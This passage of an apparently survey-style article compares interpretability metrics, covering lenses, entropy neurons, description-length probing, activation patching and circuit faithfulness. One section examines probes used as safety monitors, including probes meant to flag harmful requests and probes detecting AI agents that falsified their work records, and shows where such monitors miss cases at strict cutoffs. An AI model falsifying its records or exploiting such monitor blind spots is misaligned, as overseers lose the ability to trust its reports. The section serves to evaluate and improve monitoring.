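The same experiments show that two lenses can have nearly the same KL from the model's output and still differ in their top choices. One lens design with a restricted form of the matrix A had a mean KL of 0.539, compared with 0.543 for the standard tuned lens. Yet averaged over layers, the two lenses had the same top choice at only 79% of positions. At the other 21%, a statement such as "the model favours this token at this layer" depends on which lens the researcher trained.

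A readable layer is not necessarily a useful place to intervene. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked types of component by how much toxic vocabulary they found with the lenses and by how much toxicity fell when they edited each type. The rankings had a correlation of −0.43. The outputs of the feed-forward layers had the weakest toxic signal, but editing them reduced toxicity the most.

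### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons change a model's confidence but mostly don't change its answer, so they are useful for comparing the two kinds of measure. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that raising the activation of certain neurons increased the entropy of the output but barely changed the order of the tokens, and called them entropy neurons. It also found neurons with the opposite effect on entropy.

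*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. A neuron in the last layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state to almost zero, and the vectors that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely in those directions. These neurons therefore have a tiny direct effect on the logits, but they make the hidden state larger. LayerNorm then divides the hidden state by its standard deviation, which has grown, so the differences between the logits all shrink by the same factor.

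This is equivalent to raising the temperature. If an entropy neuron doubled the standard deviation in the toy example, it would have the same effect as a temperature of 2. Entropy would rise from 0.847 to 1.026, and the total variation from the original distribution would be 0.157. "Cat" would remain the top choice however strongly the neuron fired.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. They then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant did not significantly change the result for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons went through LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only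 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. The temperature analogy therefore fits the first three models much better.

When a 100-token passage appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the repeat. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced entropy during the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron normally limits this confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Accuracy would not show either effect, because the top choice is usually the same with or without the neuron.

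Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. They measured these neurons' effect using the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the token frequencies in its training text. This effect can change the tokens' ranking, unlike a pure change of temperature.

Later work found that entropy neurons do change some answers. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They recorded whether the greedy answer followed the prompt, the model's training, or neither. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. Among the prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally followed neither source, 2.5%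 switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random sets of neurons. With the entropy neurons fixed, the same switch occurred for 6.2% of such prompts in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. Among the prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally followed its training, only 0.4% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

The top choice is largely unaffected, but the few changes tend towards copying the prompt. Counting the changed answers by type was more informative here than measuring entropy, which could not have revealed this tendency.

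### Probe accuracy and description length

A lens can only show which tokens a layer favours. To find out whether a layer contains other information, researchers usually train a probe on its hidden states and report the probe's accuracy. But a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so high accuracy may be weak evidence that the hidden states contain the information.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose two probes get 100 yes-or-no labels right, one giving each correct label a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.55. Both have 100% accuracy, but the first needs about 7 bits in total and the second about 86. Sending the labels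 without a probe would take 100 bits.

The total also has to include the cost of the probe, since the receiver doesn't have it. The "online" version does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of t labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far:

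description length = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Voita and Titov used blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. If a few examples are enough to learn the task, the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. Their "variational" version instead adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels. The method remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

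They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the only way to learn the task was to memorise words. A good measure should favour the real task. The table gives the results for the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, and for the first layer that uses context.

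| Layer and measure | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer, accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Embedding layer, online description length | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual layer, accuracy | 97.5% | 91.9% |
| First contextual layer, online description length | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real parts of speech, as expected, because a word's part of speech can depend on its context while its random label never does. Description length, however, is much shorter for the real task. The variational version also removes unneeded neurons from the probe, leaving 33 and 49 in the last two layers for the real task but 214 and 137 for the random labels. The gap in description length therefore comes largely from how much harder the random labels are to learn, and a graded score for the finished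 probe alone would miss much of it.

Accuracy also depended on details of the set-up. Across ten probes of different sizes and shapes at the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. The accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers changed with the random seed. With one seed the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%, but with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Description length was shorter for the first layer with every seed.

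The evidence against accuracy is weaker in their other comparison, between the trained ELMo and a version with random weights above the embedding layer. For part of speech, the first contextual layer scored 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one, so the random model's error rate was nearly twice as high. The online description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length gave a more useful sense of the size of the difference here, but accuracy put the trained model ahead in all 14 comparisons, over seven tasks and two layers, as did the online description length. The variational description length got one wrong. For identifying which phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer needed 56.8 kilobits in the trained model and 54.3 in the random one.

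### When a probe ranks well but its cutoff fails

Researchers also use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, where x is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. Turning the score into an alarm requires a cutoff, but researchers can compute AUROC without choosing one because it depends only on the order of the scores.

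Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a cutoff of 1 catches 84% of harmful requests while flagging 16% of harmless ones. Now suppose users start writing in a different style, which lowers every score by 1.5. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the same cutoff catches only 31% of harmful requests.

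Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured this with probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They trained the probes on questions in textbook style and tested them on new questions, each rewritten in four styles with one right and one wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the "best" cutoff is close to the one that gives the highest accuracy on the test data:

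| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

Most of the accuracy lost between textbook questions and clinical notes comes from worse ranking. Accuracy on clinical notes is 14.5 percentage points lower at the fixed cutoff, and still 11.5 points lower with the best cutoff for each style. Mishra and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but not their ranking. The best cutoff does move from one end of the scale to the other, but some of that movement may occur because they used whichever layer's probe ranked best for each style, so the cutoffs can come from different probes.

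For another model, Gemma-3-4B, the fixed cutoff did more harm than the drop in accuracy suggests. Between textbook and colloquial style, AUROC fell from 0.768 to 0.701 and accuracy from 69.5% to 61.5%. But the reported accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines two kinds of error) imply that the probe accepted only 33% of correct answers, down from 66%. It also accepted fewer wrong answers, 10% instead of 27%, which kept accuracy from falling further. Across all four models, rescaling the scores with labelled examples from each style cut the average gap between the probes' stated confidence and their actual accuracy from 0.341 to 0.135. Only one of 16 combinations of model and style reached the usual standard of 0.05.

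The same problem can arise when the model changes instead of the data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027. Such a small change is plausible because a 30-degree rotation leaves 87% of the separation along the old direction (cos 30° ≈ 0.87). However, AUROC would be equally stable if every score had shifted by the same amount, so this result alone doesn't show that the old cutoffs still work.

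Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt, a baseline that serves a similar purpose to a control task. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the original prompts, where harmless questions deliberately contain alarming words. On a second set of prompts, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not.

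A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the cutoffs people would use, even if the data doesn't change. AUROC is the average share of positives caught across false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 2% contribute at most 0.02 to it, so a probe that caught no positives below that rate could still have an AUROC of 0.98.

*AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes on the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read records of AI agents at work, to detect whether an agent had falsified something. On records from Google's Gemini, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the cutoff was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even at the stricter setting, someone reviewing a million turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so for this use the share caught at a fixed false-positive rate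 matters far more than the AUROC.

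## Flips, probabilities, logit differences and KL in activation patching

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another run on a slightly different prompt. The statistic they use to summarize the change in output can determine which components look important.

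### The three runs

A standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads this prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
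2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between token positions). If a patch shifts the output back towards "Mary", that component carries information about which name was repeated.

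Patching in this direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ. If the answer needs two components working together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is sufficient alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it.

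Suppose only the two names have any real probability, and let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". LD is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and three components each contribute 2 logits to the difference. The researcher patches them one after another, leaving the earlier patches in place:

| Measure | Effect of a patch | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1 if the top choice changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
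| Probability | rise in P(Mary) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Log-probability | rise in log P(Mary) | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence | fall in KL from the clean output | 1.64 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Logit difference | rise in LD ÷ (clean LD − corrupted LD) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three components do the same thing, but only the logit difference scores them equally. A flip count credits only the second. If the researcher patches them separately, as is usual in a first search, each moves LD from −3 to −1 and the flip count is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and recommend continuous measures for exploring. They consider accuracy a good fit for confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

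The logit difference behaves this way because the model's last hidden state is a sum of its components' outputs. Apart from the rescaling by LayerNorm, each component adds a fixed amount to LD, whatever the others have added. But a patch can also raise LD by damaging the model. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours "John", so a patch that only made the two names equally likely would raise LD from −3 to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

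### Two graded measures that disagree

In an early case from Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experiments, the choice of measure changed the finding. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of attention heads. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda patched every head on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Both heads met this threshold under logit difference and KL, but 11.10 did not under probability.

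The average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the cutoff at −0.027. A negative head therefore had to lower the probability to 0.003 or less. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, to about 0.008, which is nearly a fourfold reduction but falls short of the cutoff.

The two-standard-deviation rule is a threshold, and a rule of 1.5 would have detected this head. A second experiment shows that the more fundamental problem is that probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Neither negative head could then be detected using probability, but both were still detectable using the logit difference.

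They found a larger disagreement in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, such as the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had placed this recall in feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched five adjacent feed-forward layers at a time at every token. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens:

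| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in a similar one ("The Colosseum") | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the swap, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the two measures rank the tokens in opposite orders. A hard threshold can't explain this, because both measures are graded and the ratio involves no cutoff. A likely cause is that probability exaggerates strong effects when the answer starts out improbable. With two options and a starting logit difference of −4, a shift of 1 logit raises the answer's probability by 3 percentage points, and a shift of 4 logits raises it by 48.

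The corruption method can also distort every measure at once. With noise, probability and KL both marked head 0.10 as harmful, although it helps with the task, and the logit difference also gave it a negative effect, though a smaller one. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training. They recommend corrupting inputs by swapping tokens and measuring the logit difference, and they generally advise against using probability. They tested models with at most six billion parameters, but probability can't fall below zero in a model of any size.

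### Log-odds near certainty

Log-probability removes the floor, since a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a change of 1.3 nats, but it still has a ceiling. When the probability of the right answer rises from 99% to 99.9999%, its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats. Yet the chance of any other answer has fallen from one in a hundred to one in a million. The log-odds capture this:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

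The log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8, a change of 9.2. Log-odds compare one answer with all the others combined, whereas a logit difference compares it with one specific alternative. If there are only two options, the two measures are equal.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used log-odds to study how Llama-2-7b-chat obeys an instruction not to say a particular word. On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one. They split the model's last hidden state into the outputs of 1,057 components. They patched each output from a run where the right answer was forbidden into a run where it was allowed, and ranked the components by the change in log-odds. The top 35 together suppressed the answer as strongly as all 1,057.

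A measure without a ceiling is useful here because the model often starts out confident. Suppose a component multiplies the odds against the right answer by 100. It would lower a probability of 99.9999% to 99.99%, but a probability of 50% to about 1%. The log-odds fall by 4.6 in both cases. Wang and colleagues also interpret each change as the weight of a piece of evidence, because the log-odds contributions of independent evidence add up.

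One of their examples shows how a flip can overstate a component's role. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions cut this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top choice. Patching a single head made "California" the top choice again, with a probability of only 37.3%. Judged by top choice, this head accounts for the whole failure, but patching it restored only 25% of the lost probability and 21% of the lost log-odds.

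Log-odds have the opposite weakness as a measure of what users will see. Moving from 99% to 99.9999% increases log-odds twice as much as moving from 50% to 99%, but it changes only about one sampled answer in a hundred and no greedily decoded answers.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch part of a component's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched single directions in GPT-2 Small on the same task. If v is a vector of length 1, and a and b are a component's activations in two runs, patching from a into b along v gives

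b + (v·a − v·b)v

so the activation changes only along v. The two prompts differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. A successful patch makes the model treat the names as if they were in the other order and write the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Makelov and colleagues measured success in two ways. The fractional logit-difference decrease is 1 − (patched LD / original LD), where LD is the logit difference between the two names. It is 0% if LD doesn't change and 100% if the two names end up with equal logits. Interchange accuracy is a flip rate, the share of patches after which the model's top choice is the wrong name.

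| What they patched | Fractional logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction to which later heads are most sensitive | 111.5% | 45.1% |

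Before patching, the logit difference averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% decrease leaves 1.9, or odds of about 6.5 to 1, so the right name still usually wins. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because circuits often have several components that send the same signal. Three components with this effect would together reverse the answer, although each alone seldom does.

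But the feed-forward direction is also their main example of an illusion. It combines a part that differs between the two prompts but cannot affect the output with a part that could change the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the sum of the two parts uses the variation in the first to activate the second.

They show this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. For an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the input of 5 into the input of 1 along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, but the second value is 0 for every input, and the first has no effect on the output.

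In GPT-2 Small, patching the whole layer did not reproduce the effect, and removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of it. A researcher who looked only at flips might have dismissed this direction correctly, but for the wrong reason. A large graded effect shows that a patch can change the output, but not that the model normally uses this mechanism.

In the last row, the average decrease exceeds 100%, but fewer than half of the patches made the wrong name the top choice. Large reversals on some prompts may have raised the average, or a third token may sometimes have been the top choice.

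### KL as the target for a circuit

After scoring individual components, researchers often look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used KL to automate this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's signal in turn with one from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL from the full model's output by less than a chosen cutoff, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. Although KL is a graded measure, ACDC applies a threshold to each connection, and many small losses below the cutoff can add up.

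The main argument for KL is that it penalises a circuit for leaving out negative components such as head 11.10. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, and a circuit without the negative heads has 4.5. By logit difference, the circuit recovers 129% of the behaviour, and the excess could hide the absence of some helpful components as well. KL counts any departure from the full model's distribution as an error. If the two names are the only possible outputs, KL is 0.011 for this circuit and 0.020 for a circuit with a logit difference of 2.5.

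The drawback of KL is that it also counts changes that may be irrelevant. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 2%, "the" 20% and everything else 18%. A circuit gives them 90%, 3%, 3% and 4%. The odds between the names are 30 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference and the top choice match, but KL is 0.40 (counting "everything else" as one option). The circuit reproduces the model's relative preference between the two names, but not the total probability of either name appearing.

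Researchers disagree about whether this unexplained remainder should count against a hypothesis tested with causal scrubbing, a method from *Causal scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022). A researcher states which activations are interchangeable under a hypothesis, replaces them with activations from other prompts, and measures how much of the model's performance survives. Often only part of it does. One view is that a hypothesis about the main mechanism need not account for everything. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

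The opposing argument is that the remainder may contain a second mechanism, or components that work against the first, and a percentage cannot show this. Even full recovery of average performance can hide a change in behaviour. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two values. The average loss is unchanged, so measured recovery is 100%. With two options per prompt, the mean KL between the original and scrubbed outputs is 0.91.

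How much the remainder matters depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is about how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", the missing probability of "the" is irrelevant and a logit difference is the better test, as long as overshooting also counts as an error. If the hypothesis is that the circuit explains the model's output on these prompts, it fails to explain the remainder, and KL is appropriate.

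### Does KL choose the better circuit?

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether KL can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. It used four tasks in pretrained models, including indirect object identification, and ten small models with known mechanisms. Matching sizes matters because a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour anyway.

To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on every excluded connection. Resampling uses signals from another prompt, mean ablation uses averages, and zero ablation uses zeros. They then gave each circuit two scores:

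- **Faithfulness** is the mean KL from the full model's output to the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, where lower is better.
- **Behaviour** is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit and the full model have the same top choice. On the year-comparison task it is instead the share of correct answers. They always measured behaviour with resampling.

A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better KL has the worse behaviour.

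They first made circuits by hand, exchanging some components of a known circuit for an equal number from outside it. With resampling, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks. They then ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds each and compared circuits from the same method. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask that selects connections. These are the shares of pairs that KL misranked on the pretrained-model tasks:

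| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Other graded scores did about as badly. Across the four methods with resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%. In the small models with known mechanisms, the logit difference misranked many more pairs (21.7%) than KL (8.7%) or the probability difference (7.4%). On the pretrained-model tasks, all three scores misranked the same pair in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between them did not guarantee a correct ranking.

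Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive the replaced signals, so they compute under conditions that don't occur in the full model. One circuit may be less affected by this than another without being a better account of how the model works.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals on the excluded connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, at five sizes. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the circuit with better behaviour the better KL on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

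### Metric disagreement or altered context?

"Worse" in this study mostly means that the circuit matches fewer of the full model's top choices. This measure will inevitably disagree with KL in some cases, because a flip can occur at low KL when the margin is small. Suppose circuit A noticeably changes the probabilities on every prompt but never changes the top choice, while circuit B reproduces the probabilities almost exactly but flips the top choice on two prompts with small margins. Circuit B ranks higher by KL, although A ranks higher by top-choice agreement. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, and that matching outputs does not prove that a circuit has the right mechanism.

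In the resampling column, both scores come from circuits running on the same kind of replaced signals, because Geng and colleagues measured behaviour with resampling too. Altered context therefore cannot by itself explain the difference between the rankings. The scores differ only in the measure and the sample of prompts, so the figures of 13.2% to 24.4% reflect metric disagreement and sampling error, although the replaced signals may make the disagreement more common.

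Most of these reversals are also tiny, with a median gap in behaviour of 0.67 percentage points. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this gap is two answers out of 300. A different sample of prompts could easily reverse it. To measure the sampling error, one could rank the circuits by top-choice agreement on the validation prompts and count how many pairs that ranking gets wrong on the test prompts.

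The evidence for altered context is stronger when the replacement changes. The circuits and their behaviour scores stay the same across the columns below, so any increase comes from running the circuits on different signals when computing KL. The second row, calculated from Geng and colleagues' counts, includes only reversals with a gap of at least five points:

| Pairs that KL misranked, pretrained-model tasks | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
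|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Gap of at least 5 points | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Serious reversals are rare with resampling and 14 times as common with zero ablation. The handmade circuits for the year-comparison task show the same pattern. Misranking rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, where the circuit with the better KL score was on average 25.5 points worse. Metric disagreement alone can't explain these increases. But they don't establish that resampling ranks circuits correctly, because the behaviour score was also based on resampling.

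The restoration experiment is weaker evidence than its result of 96 out of 100 suggests. Geng and colleagues excluded very small gaps and pairs that KL misranked on only one set of prompts, which removes much of the sampling error. But the search had many chances to succeed. If each selection had an independent 5% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The attempts were not independent, and the held-out check shows that the successful selections also work on new prompts, but not that they specifically correct errors. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A natural control would be to apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and measure how often it makes KL favour the worse circuit.

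They also did not measure behaviour again after restoring the signals. In the 50 resampling cases, 49 of which they reversed, the circuit counted as better had been rated that way while the signals were replaced. Restoring the signals changed the conditions for KL, but the behaviour score still came from the earlier conditions. The result shows that KL rankings are sensitive to context, but not that context caused the original disagreement.

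Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, provide separate evidence that replaced signals have large effects. They distinguish the harm a replacement does by deleting information about the current prompt from the harm it can do by "spoofing" later layers with false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activation with the single constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the full model's predictions. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss, because its loss is an average over constants, none of which has a lower loss than the best constant. Any additional loss from such a replacement therefore comes from spoofing.

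For the median component on indirect object identification, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. So most of the loss that the usual methods measure is spoofing. Li and Janson also correlated each method's ranking of components with the ranking from carefully matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant.

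These figures concern single components, not whole circuits, but they fit Geng and colleagues' finding that zero ablation misranks the most circuits. They fit the results for the other two methods less well, since resampling causes more spoofing than mean ablation but produced fewer misrankings. This is probably because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Measuring behaviour with the best constants instead would remove that advantage.

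## Neurons and features treated as on or off

A circuit shows which components a behaviour depends on, but not what each component responds to. To find out, researchers look for a description, such as "dogs", that fits the inputs on which a neuron is active. A neuron's activation is a number, so they usually have to decide how high it must be for the neuron to count as active.

### How the cutoff changes the label

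Three rules are common for deciding which inputs count as active. A percentile rule counts a fixed share of inputs, those with the highest activations. A zero rule counts every input with a positive activation, and a fixed-level rule counts every input whose activation reaches some other value, such as 1. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for labelling neurons in image models, used a percentile rule. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) follows it in some of its experiments and counts the top 0.5% of activations as active.

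Network Dissection scored each possible label for a neuron by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose we measure a neuron's activations on 20 images. They are 9 and 8 on two dogs, 5 and 4 on two cats, 2 on a horse, 0.5 on a cow and 0 on 14 vehicles.

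| Rule | Active images | "Dog" | "Pet" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, IoU | 2 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top 20%, IoU | 4 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| At least 1, IoU | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | **0.83** |
| Above 0, IoU | 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | **1.00** |
| No cutoff, correlation | – | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.80 |

Each of the three labels matches perfectly under one of the cutoffs. The neuron responds strongly to dogs, moderately to cats and weakly to other animals, which no single label describes. Correlation with the graded activations is highest for "pet", but it doesn't show that dogs activate the neuron about twice as much as cats. The result at the fixed level also depends on the neuron's scale. If every activation doubled, the cow would reach 1 and the third row would match the fourth, while the other rows would stay the same.

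A percentile rule has a different problem, because it counts the same share of inputs as active for every neuron. If a neuron counts as active on 0.5% of inputs and a concept appears in 0.1% of them, their IoU cannot exceed 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each class appears in about 0.1% of images. A top-0.5% cutoff therefore favours broader categories over single classes, even for a neuron that detects one class perfectly.

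*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) simulated a more extreme case, with a top-5% cutoff and a concept that appears in 0.1% of inputs. The neuron was active on 90% of the inputs with the concept, but its IoU was only 0.018. The highest possible IoU in this case was 0.02. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, was 95%, but this is no more informative because a label that never applied to any input would have the same accuracy.

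### Which metrics can recognise a good description?

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics for judging neuron descriptions. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on pets and a set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of active images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description on which the neuron is active. (Some studies use the two names the other way round.)

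| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too broad, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the others. Many studies still measure only recall because it takes less work. People need to label only the images that activate the neuron.

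Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept labels and deletes half of them at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass each test, a metric had to give a score more than 0.001 lower for over 90% of neurons. This applied to both real neurons and simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

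Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. The table shows these five metrics and six that failed, with the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | What it measures | Activations | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | linear relationship between activation and label | graded | 99.4% | 99.9% |
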